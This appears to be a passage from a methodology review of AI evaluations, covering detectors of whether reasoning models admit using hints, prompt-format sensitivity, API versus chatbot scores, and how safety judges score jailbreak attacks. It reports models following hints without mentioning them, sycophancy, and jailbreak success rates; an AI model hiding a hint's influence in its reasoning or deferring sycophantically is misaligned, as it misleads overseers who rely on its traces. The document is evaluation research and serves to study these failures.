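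The published figures for the patterns alone are inconsistent. The overall rate is 74.4%, but the rates for the five kinds of hint imply about 82%. Depending on which is correct, the panel added either 8 points or less than one. The comparison with Sonnet is unaffected because both of its columns match their totals.

### Mention and reliance

Young attributes the disagreement mainly to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical sycophancy case, the model mentions the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry, and says its analysis also leads to B. This trace passes under the patterns because it mentions the professor, but fails under Sonnet because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

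This explanation fits the sycophancy results well. A trace can't state reliance on a hint without mentioning it, so Sonnet should rarely pass a trace that the other detector fails. It did so in only 2 of 2,034 cases. The patterns alone passed 96.8% of these traces, so the panel had little influence on the result.

A difference in definition can't explain the 722 traces that only Sonnet passed. None of them matched a pattern, and the panel then failed them using the same prompt as Sonnet. The likely causes are the choice of judge models and the amount of text each one saw.

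Most of these cases involved metadata and grader hints. In one of Young's metadata examples, the model writes that D fits "the expected format", and Sonnet counts this as an implicit reference to the tags. The judge's instructions are to fail any trace that doesn't mention the hint, so Sonnet may well be mistaken here. Young had no human labels to settle such cases, so it is unknown how much of the overall 12.9-point gap comes from definitions and how much from errors.

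Mentions are useful for monitoring a model for outside influence, because even a passing reference to the professor gives the reader something to investigate. They are weaker evidence of candour. The model that "also" arrives at B had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its account may be misleading even though it mentions the hint. A pattern can also match a trace that only restates the prompt. Chua and Evans avoided this by telling their judge to reject simple repetition and require a description of the hint's effect.

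These detectors check only what the model wrote, so none of them measures whether it relied on the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested this more directly. They took reasoning traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, selected those that never mentioned the hint, and gave them back to the model with the question but not the hint. In many settings this raised the probability of the hinted answer, which shows that the hint had influenced the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned.

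### How much of the trace the judges saw

The panel received only 4,000 characters of each trace. Sonnet received up to 8,000, with the middle removed from longer traces. At roughly four characters per token, 4,000 characters would cover a median-length trace from MiniMax-M2.5 (827 tokens) but only about a quarter of one from OLMo-3-7B (3,818 tokens).

Truncation usually keeps the beginning of a trace. If the panel saw only that part, it would have missed cases where a model worked through the problem and then followed the hint at the end. This would lower the admission rate, especially for models that write long traces. The rate could also be too high if a model followed the hint early and then reasoned independently in the part the panel didn't see.

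The results for individual models don't show clearly whether the panel missed late admissions. OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the second-longest traces and scored higher with Sonnet (81.0%) than with the patterns and panel (71.9%), as expected if the panel had missed some. But OLMo-3-7B wrote even longer traces and scored much lower with Sonnet (56.9% against 80.2%). The only other model that scored higher with Sonnet, Seed-1.6-Flash, wrote some of the shortest traces.

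Shortening the traces for the panel can't explain the sycophancy gap, since nearly all the sycophancy traces matched a pattern and never reached the panel. Shortening them for Sonnet might explain some of it, if models deferred to the professor in the removed part. Running one judge on both the full and shortened versions of the same traces would measure the effect, but Young didn't do this.

Whether one searches the reasoning or the final answer matters even more. In *Lie to Me*, Young also searched both for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the system prompt had asked for the final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed this instruction could not mention a hint there.

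Keyword searches can also produce false positives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which compares the same two kinds of text, counts a metadata hint as acknowledged if the word "source" appears anywhere, so it would count a physics answer that mentions a light source.

### Changes in rank

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. With Sonnet, OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to say how closely the detectors agree. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

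The averaging method can also change the ranking. The overall rates count every switch equally, so the kinds of hint that most often change a model's answer have the most weight. When the five kinds count equally, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to third with the same Sonnet verdicts. Its score barely changes, but the scores of several models above it fall. GPT-OSS-120B drops from 84.9% to 65.1%, partly because it admitted only 16.7% of the consistency hints that changed its answer.

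An admission rate also leaves out how often hints work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore report a second rate, which can be written as

unadmitted influence = share of runs that follow the hint × (1 − admission rate)

Applying this to Young's data changes the comparison between Seed-1.6-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Seed had the lowest admission rate with Sonnet, 39.7%, but it switched to the hinted answer in only 612 of 2,490 hinted runs, compared with 1,308 for Qwen. Seed therefore switched without admitting the hint's influence in 14.8% of its hinted runs, and Qwen did so in 16.7%.

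### Changing only the judge

Gema and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the judge while keeping its instructions the same. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with clues to the user's preferences, such as political views. The clues appeared in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna then scored the same traces with the same rubric, which has separate labels for mentioning a preference and for stating an intention to tailor the answer to it.

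GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated intentions in every model's traces than the other judge did. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.85, so some models changed places. The main findings held with both judges. For example, models stated the intention more often when the clue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool.

The rankings agree more closely here than in Young's comparison, perhaps because both judges used the same definition. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two correlations doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Even when judges share a definition, their rates aren't interchangeable.

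### Comparisons that hold

Rates are easiest to compare when they come from the same detector, hints and questions. Even then, each model is scored on different cases, because the denominator contains only its own switches. The detector may also misread some models' traces more often than others'.

With either detector, Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in Young's data, and models admit consistency hints less often than grader or unethical hints. Sycophancy hints have the highest admission rate of the five with the patterns and panel, but the second lowest with Sonnet. *Lie to Me* concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning sycophancy and consistency hints, but this conclusion relies on Sonnet's verdicts.

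Comparisons between studies are much weaker. The table gives five of the published rates for DeepSeek-R1:

| Study | Hints | Detector | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Six kinds | A different Sonnet-based judge | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Judge that requires a description of the hint's effect | 59% |
| Young | Professor's opinion | Sonnet 4 | 62.1% |
| Young | Five kinds | Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
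| Young | Five kinds | Patterns and panel | 94.8% |

The last two rows come from the same traces, so the detector accounts for the whole 20-point difference between them. The gap between Anthropic's 39% and Young's 74.8% has several possible causes. Young's hints were more explicit: the grader hint described the grading system in plain English, where Anthropic used code, and the unethical hint included an instruction to use the stolen answer. Young also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after Anthropic's study, and the two studies gave their judges different prompts. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model became more candid. Running one detector on both studies' traces would show how much of the gap comes from detection, though the differences in hints and model version would remain.

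## New outputs from differently written prompts

The published rates for DeepSeek-R1 came from hints with different wording. Measuring how much the wording mattered would require a re-generation study, which collects new outputs for each prompt. Many such studies keep a question's content the same and change only how it is written out.

### One question, four prompts

Here is a question in the style of TruthfulQA, written out four ways:

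```
1. Plain text, without a chat template

Question: What happens if you smash a mirror?
A. You get seven years of bad luck.
B. You get broken glass.
Answer:

2. Different separators

Question - What happens if you smash a mirror? || A. You get
seven years of bad luck. || B. You get broken glass. || Answer -

3. Different option labels

Question: What happens if you smash a mirror?
(1) You get seven years of bad luck.
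(2) You get broken glass.
Answer:

4. The first version, with a chat template

(marker that opens the user's turn)
Question: What happens if you smash a mirror?
A. You get seven years of bad luck.
B. You get broken glass.
Answer:
(marker that closes the user's turn)
(marker that opens the model's turn)
```

A language model receives these as four different sequences of tokens, though most people would treat them as the same question. The model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token. In training data, text laid out like version 1 often continues with a letter. Version 4 ends where the model's own turn begins, and a model trained on conversations may start a full sentence there. Developers train models on many phrasings, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models still do worse on valid phrasings missing from their training.

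If the model answers version 3 with "2", a parser that looks for a letter will find nothing, so the score can fall even when the model picks the same option.

Suppose a model is marked right on 700 of 1,000 questions (70%) with one layout and 560 (56%) with another. If the parser read every reply, the model gave 140 fewer right answers with the second layout. If the parser read all but 200 replies, all of them to the second layout, then 560 of the 800 it could read were right, which is also 70%, and the model's choices may not have changed. Readers need the number of parse failures to know which explanation is correct.

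### The 76-point gap of 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the effect of prompt formatting widely known in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts that contained worked examples. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. A gap that large was not typical, but accuracy still depended on format in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning.

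They also found that a format's effect on one model only weakly predicted its effect on another. Giving every model the same format therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the format may suit some models better than others.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for each model.

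| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% to 52.0% | 41.9% to 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% to 65.0% | 47.0% to 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% to 60.2% | 59.2% to 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% to 80.2% | 67.2% to 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% to 78.6% | Not tested |

The effect was large on MMLU and much smaller on ARC-Challenge, so a result from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

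Su and colleagues write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, which is true if each model gets a different separator. In the detailed MMLU results, when the three small models share a separator, Qwen ranks first for 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma for five, and Llama for none.

One possible explanation is that models do better with familiar separators. In a public dataset for training chat models, the line break was by far the most common of the five separators that Su and colleagues counted, and it was among the best for the open models. But the exclamation mark, an unusual separator, did about as well. It was also the third-worst choice for GPT-4o. Telling Qwen which character separated the examples raised its average MMLU score by 14.2 points, which suggests that it had trouble finding where one example ended and the next began.

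Scoring may also have affected these figures. For the open models, the researchers used a chat template and compared option probabilities, which can fail when the model doesn't begin its reply with a letter. GPT-4o wrote its answers, and the standard parser couldn't read them properly, so the researchers wrote one that accepts a letter at the start of a reply or after a word such as "answer". GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators, and its lowest score, 33.0%, came with the question mark. Without a parse rate for that run, we can't tell whether GPT-4o chose worse answers or wrote them in a form the parser missed.

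### How much of the effect is scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. When they compared option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When the model wrote its answers and a judge model scored them, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The change in scoring method also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

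This comparison changes two things at once, because option probabilities involve no written answer. On MATH, the models wrote answers that either a parser or a judge evaluated. The parser could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both, so a well-built parser can be enough.

Some sensitivity remained even with the judge, as the correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 on GPQA. People also read one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA. The models ran without random sampling, so the template probably changed whether the answer was correct for about a quarter of the questions. Such gains and losses can cancel out in a benchmark average, but not in a hint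 test, which counts individual changes of answer.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports parse rates alongside accuracy. Mehta put the same questions from seven benchmarks into five "wrappers", which called for a plain answer, a JSON object (structured data), named fields, named fields between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. The table shows the average gap between each model's best and worst wrapper, in percentage points.

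| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in parse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's gap is as large as the one from 2023, but much of it reflects replies that the parser could not read. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence (the marks around a block of code), although the instructions ruled out such formatting. The parser could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all models and wrappers, each additional percentage point of parse rate was associated with about 0.8 points of accuracy.

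Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left little room for replies to the wrapper that asked for reasoning first. When he ran the same prompt five times, the answers differed in 42.3% of cases. If researchers run each prompt only once, some of the differences they attribute to formatting will be due to chance.

Parse rates can also show that a format effect is real. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into stages and gave each stage only the previous stage's output. They measured how much this reduced accuracy compared with showing every stage the original problem. For Gemma-3-12B, the drop was 36.5 points when one stage had to pass on the quantities as a list, and 11.5 points when it passed them on as prose.

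At least 95.5% of the final answers parsed in every run, so parse failures could have lowered each accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The 25-point gap between list and prose is calculated from four accuracies, and parse failures could account for at most 9 of those 25 points.

### Results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, alongside open models. One set of changes added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Another altered the words with typos, split words or extra spaces. The table shows the drop, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA.

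| Model | Padding around the prompt | Changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

The paper concludes that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. The table supports this for altered words but not for padding, which barely affected the two commercial models. Their small drops may be partly noise, because each figure is the worst result from several variants, each run only once. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to other settings.

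A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That figure covers every kind of change in the study, including typos and paraphrases, so it doesn't measure how often formatting alone would reorder models.

### Value surveys and safety tests

Some researchers give language models the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare values across countries. These questions have no right answer, so if a change of layout shifts the measured values, no drop in accuracy reveals it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) presented the response scale both from "not at all important" to "very important" and in reverse. It also asked for either the option's number or its full text. Responses varied greatly with both the order of the scale and the answer format.

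In surveys of models' cultural alignment, a parse failure may be a refusal. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tried 30 versions of its prompts and tracked refusals for each model and question. It argues that contested questions are the most likely to trigger refusals, and that safety training can therefore make a model less usable for such surveys. If an evaluator drops the refusals, the models' averages will be based on different sets of answers.

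There is much less evidence on how prompt format affects refusal tests and other safety scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls format sensitivity in safety evaluation "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". The best-known results come from tests of knowledge and reasoning. TruthfulQA is an exception, but the *Brittlebench* figures above average it with five other tests. Format could plausibly affect whether a model refuses as well as which option it picks, but the size of the effect on refusals can't be inferred from knowledge tests.

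### The same prompt in an API and a chatbot

Evaluators usually access commercial models through an API, which lets a program send text to the model, while most people use a chat website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared the two for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompts from nine benchmarks through both, with five runs per condition.

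Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through the chat interface. On TruthfulQA, the average was 92.0% through the API and 89.1% in chat. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 89.0% through the API and 80.3% in chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.3% through both. The ranking of the systems on this test hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96.

The gap was larger on a test of sycophancy, which uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a version that reverses the moral roles, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. The average score was 79.1% through the API and 67.2% through the chat interface. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 72.6% to 44.2%.

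Unreadable replies can't explain these differences. The researchers reduced the chatbots' replies to plain text, used the same parser for both conditions, and extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. They also read the replies that the parser had marked wrong or unreadable in each system's worst run, and found that it had misread 10 of 253 on TruthfulQA.

Prompt formatting also can't explain the gap, because the researchers kept it the same. To keep it the same on one website, which turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, they used software that entered the text without pasting it.

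However, the text that reaches the model may still differ, because chatbots add hidden instructions called system prompts. To test their effect, the researchers added publicly circulated copies of these instructions to the API requests. The table shows the sycophancy scores, with higher scores meaning less sycophancy.

| System | API | API with system prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
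| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The added text lowered Gemini's score by 29.9 points and raised Claude Opus's by 8.8. But it brought only GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its chat score, and it moved two systems further from theirs. Across these five systems and all nine benchmarks, the average size of the gap from the chat score fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied system prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so this result doesn't rule out the real ones as a cause.

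Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy in the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. They couldn't check whether the API and the chatbot ran exactly the same model. An API score therefore describes the model as accessed through the API, and the chatbot may score differently for reasons outsiders can't identify.

### When the chat template is missing

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, a program has to add the chat template, which it usually reads from the model file. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found one exception among the 11 models in its safety study. The file for Gemma 4 31B contains only a placeholder that passes the prompt through unchanged, and Ollama, the program that ran the model, adds the actual markers.

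If a different program relied on the placeholder, it would send the prompt without any markers, and nothing would report an error.

Gu and colleagues measured the template's effect on safety by running 320 attack prompts and 320 control prompts, each with and without the template. The control prompts made harmful requests on the same topics in plain words. Under a fixed rule, a response counted as degenerate if it was empty, shorter than 40 characters, or stuck repeating a phrase or character.

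| Degenerate responses | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 0.3% | 76.9% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Almost all of the degenerate responses to the bare prompts were repetition loops. Degenerate responses were about equally common for both kinds of prompt, so they came from the missing template rather than from the attacks. Gu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't estimate the template's effect on safety from the change in harm rates, because the judges had labelled many of the loops as harmful.

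Removing the template entirely is too drastic a test because it stops the model from working normally. A better experiment would compare two templates that both produce fluent text. The researchers did check whether the two versions of Ollama they used applied different templates to Gemma. The text was identical, and prompts of five shapes had the same number of tokens in both versions. The software version therefore probably doesn't explain why Gemma's results differed between the two rounds of their study.

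A missing template is fairly easy to notice if somebody reads the outputs, unlike the misplaced whitespace tokens that Beyer and colleagues describe.

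## Safety scores and the text that reaches the judge

In a safety test, the attack success rate depends on the model being tested, the text the judge receives, and how a script parses the judge's verdict.

### From response to label

A response ends when the model stops by itself or reaches a length limit. The script then keeps or removes any reasoning the model wrote out. A model may discuss a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse it, so a judge that receives both parts could label a refusal harmful. A judge can also mislabel meaningless output. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which the judge labelled responses containing only special tokens as harmful, and the researchers then filtered them out.

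Next, the script inserts the response into the judge's prompt, usually alongside the request. If an attack disguised the request, the evaluator can insert either the disguised version or the plain original. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, gave the judges the disguised message. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an industry consortium, used the plain request, so its judge didn't have to work out what the user wanted.

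A rule then converts the judge's reply into a label. The table shows the rules for four judges. Beyer and colleagues used the first two, which come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two published sets of harmful requests.

| Judge | Reply | Counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Yes or no | "Yes" is the most likely token |
| StrongREJECT | Score from 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Zhang | Score from 0 to 5 and a reason, as a JSON object | 4 or 5 |
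| Maple and colleagues | Two scores from 0 to 2 | Either score is 2 |

These rules define harm differently. Under Zhang's, an agent that agrees to a forbidden request gets a 4 even if it adds that it lacks the access to carry it out. In the MLCommons benchmark, one score measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives usable help. A response that condemns the act but includes working instructions therefore counts as harmful. (For privacy and sexual content, only the second score applies.)

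### Generating the response

Most safety studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Chatbots usually sample from several likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may comply in some sampled responses. Beyer and colleagues argue that greedy decoding can make models look safer than they are in use, and they recommend sampling several responses and judging each separately.

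Chouldechova and colleagues had Llama 2 chat models generate 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts, under each of 49 sampling settings. Under most settings, a single response was harmful about 20% of the time. When they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses was harmful, the success rate was higher and rose as the settings became more random.

The model's input format matters too. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts and several reasonable setups. It succeeded on 77% of prompts with the chat template that Meta recommends and on 85% with the default template of a popular software library. With Meta's template and compressed model weights, the rate was 71%, and without a system message it was 47%. With only 100 prompts, the 8-point gap between templates could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large to be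 chance. The attack searched for new prompts in each setup, so these figures reflect the setup's effect on both the search and the responses.

### Where the response stops

There is no standard limit on response length. Some studies limit how many tokens the tested model may generate, while others limit how many response tokens the judge receives. The two limits can cut a response at different points because models divide text into tokens differently. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the whole response, up to the point where the model ends its turn, since that is what a user would see. They did so in their own experiments, although for one attack they limited the tested model to 256 tokens during the search. A statement that the judge received untruncated responses therefore doesn't rule out an earlier limit on generation.

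A short limit can bias the score in either direction. If a response has a long introduction, the limit may remove the harmful part and make the model look safer. But some models begin by agreeing and then switch to a safe answer, and a limit that keeps only the opening makes them look more dangerous.

HarmBench reported that attack success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the extra length made the responses safer, because adding text to the end of a harmful response rarely makes it harmless. They suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

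Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, added a long harmless passage to responses and left the harmful content in place. The share of harmful responses that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 24%, and it reached 94% with longer passages. The share rose from 2% to 100% for WildGuard but fell from 50% to 28% for ShieldGemma. The researchers added this text to mislead the judges, so ordinary long responses may have a smaller effect.

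### The same content in another style

Eiras and colleagues also tested style changes that weren't meant to mislead. They took 100 responses, half of which people had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the responses were. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

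| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase, 24 points, amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful responses. The 2-point changes are one response each and could easily be noise.

These errors, both missed harm and false alarms, can be converted into attack success rates. Half of the responses were harmful, so a perfect judge would report 50% for every style. The HarmBench judge labelled 55% of the originals harmful but only 39% of the stories. For LLaMA Guard the rate rose from 54% to 58%, because it raised more false alarms on stories. With the same harmful content, a model that tends to answer in narrative form could therefore look 16 points safer than a plainer one under the HarmBench judge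 and 4 points less safe under LLaMA Guard.

### Apologies, sources and order

Some evaluations ask a judge which of two responses is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on this task, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They used 2,303 pairs of responses and 576 prompts on five subjects, among them misinformation and self-harm.

In one test, they paired each response with a copy that differed only in a surface feature, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the changed copy minus the share in which it preferred the original. In a more realistic test, they paired responses from two different models, changed all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate moved. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges, in percentage points. A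 positive number means the judge favoured the changed response or, for order, the response that came first.

| Feature | Changed copy against original | Shift in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Order in the judge's prompt | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

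The apology said that the chatbot could not respond, but the full original response followed it. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer, while Command R tended to choose the original. In the realistic test, adding apologies raised a model's win rate by up to 15 points. An evaluator can cancel order effects by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The effect of apologies is harder to correct for because they are part of the response, and some models apologize more than others.

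Longer wording had almost no effect in the realistic test, where the whole response became longer but kept its meaning. This is consistent with the large length effects in *Know Thy Judge*, where the added text was harmless and diluted the harmful part.

Larger judges agreed more often with human annotators but weren't consistently less sensitive to surface features. A majority vote among three judges with partly opposing biases reduced the effects of these features, though apologies and response order still influenced the result. These judges date from 2023 and 2024 and compared pairs of responses, so the effects may differ in size for newer judges that label one response at a time.

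### Missing verdicts on obfuscated messages

Zhang sent 100 manipulative messages, in five categories of technique, to customer-service agents built on five models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each judged every reply. In an early run, the Claude judge failed on some of the obfuscation messages, which hide what the user is asking for. The judge could refuse to score the agent's reply and return no usable JSON, so the script recorded no score.

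In Zhang's example, the agent plainly refused the request, so its reply should have scored 0. If most of the missing verdicts were also for refusals, dropping them makes obfuscation look more effective than it was. Suppose an agent gave 100 replies to obfuscated messages and complied in 12. If the judge returns no verdict on 20 of the refusals and these are dropped, the measured success rate rises from 12% to 15% (12 of 80).

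The bias would reverse if the judge mainly refused to score replies with harmful content. Losing 6 of the 12 compliant replies would lower the rate to 6.4% (6 of 94). Recording the missing scores as 0 would be correct in the first case but would hide six successes in the second. A fallback rule that searches for refusal phrases is also risky, because it could record the judge's own refusal as a verdict that the agent had refused.

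The appendix of Zhang's paper says that the main analysis excluded the missing scores, but the methods section says that someone recovered them by hand. Excluding them could bias the rate for obfuscation in either direction. Recovering them by hand avoids that bias, but then a person scored some replies in one category while a model scored the rest.

The paper also reports that the five techniques ranked in the same order with both judges. This is partly because the statistical model gives each technique one effect and each judge one effect, so the adjusted rates must follow the same order for both judges, even if one judge fails mainly on obfuscated messages. The unadjusted rates are a better test, and their rank correlation between the two judges was 0.90, which is the value produced when two neighbours in a ranking of five swap places.

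### An attack left out of the results

Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both in plain form and altered by 12 attacks. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% under attack, but the second figure covers only 11 attacks. They excluded the other attack after finding an "evaluator limitation" during validation. It was the only one they had implemented in the category of content framing and deception, so the benchmark has no result for that category.

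The results section doesn't report whether the judge missed harm or raised false alarms on this attack. Including the attack would have made the models look safer than they are if the judge missed harm, and less safe if it raised false alarms. Leaving out an unreliable number was reasonable, but the average without it can still differ from the average for all 12.

If every attack contributes the same number of responses and the other verdicts stand, including the missing attack would put the average for all 12 between 17.1% and 25.4%. If that attack had worked as well as the most effective category, at 35.7%, the average would be 20.1%. Excluding it therefore probably had little effect on the overall figure. The exclusion could matter more when comparing two models if one was unusually vulnerable to that attack.

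The judge made errors on other attacks too. On a sample with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, even models that never gave a harmful response would have a measured harmful-response rate of 37.9%, about twice the rate reported under attack. The errors must therefore have been less common in the full benchmark, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the sample's error rates can't be used to correct the published results. The sample also contained no responses to two attacks added later.

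### When one judge allows a fair comparison

People often reply that judge errors matter little if every model is tested with the same judge, length limit and scoring rule. This is true for rankings when the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model's responses. Equal error rates are most plausible for models that write in similar styles and at similar lengths, such as two versions of one model when the training between them did not change its style.

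Even then, ratios between models can change. The MLCommons benchmark grades a model by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model, and a ratio of 3 or more earns the grade "Poor". Suppose the true rates are 30% for the model and 10% for the reference, and the judge correctly labels 90% of unsafe responses and 95% of safe ones from both. The measured rates are then 30.5% and 13.5%, a ratio of 2.3, which earns the better grade "Fair".

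A judge's error rate often differs between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error that was rare with other models. Beyer and colleagues looked for such differences by running both the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models under 10 attacks. They found lower attack success rates with StrongREJECT, as they expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks, so the choice of judge could affect rankings. It varied even among four models derived from the same version of Mistral. Without human labels, these results can't show which judge was right.

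Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison that did have human labels. An automated judge had rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 78.9%, a statistically significant gap. When people checked the responses, they rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, and the gap was no longer significant. The judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

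Comparisons between attacks also need equal error rates. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and rated 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.) The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing and varied with both the model and the attack. For undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

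These figures describe difficult cases, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals. They still show that a single judge can misrank attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. That correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

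## Audits and reproductions of published evaluations

An audit inspects each step of a published benchmark's pipeline for faults, while a reproduction reruns published work to check whether the same result comes out. Both examine pipelines as released, so the faults they find have already affected scores that people use.

### Four faults in cybersecurity benchmarks

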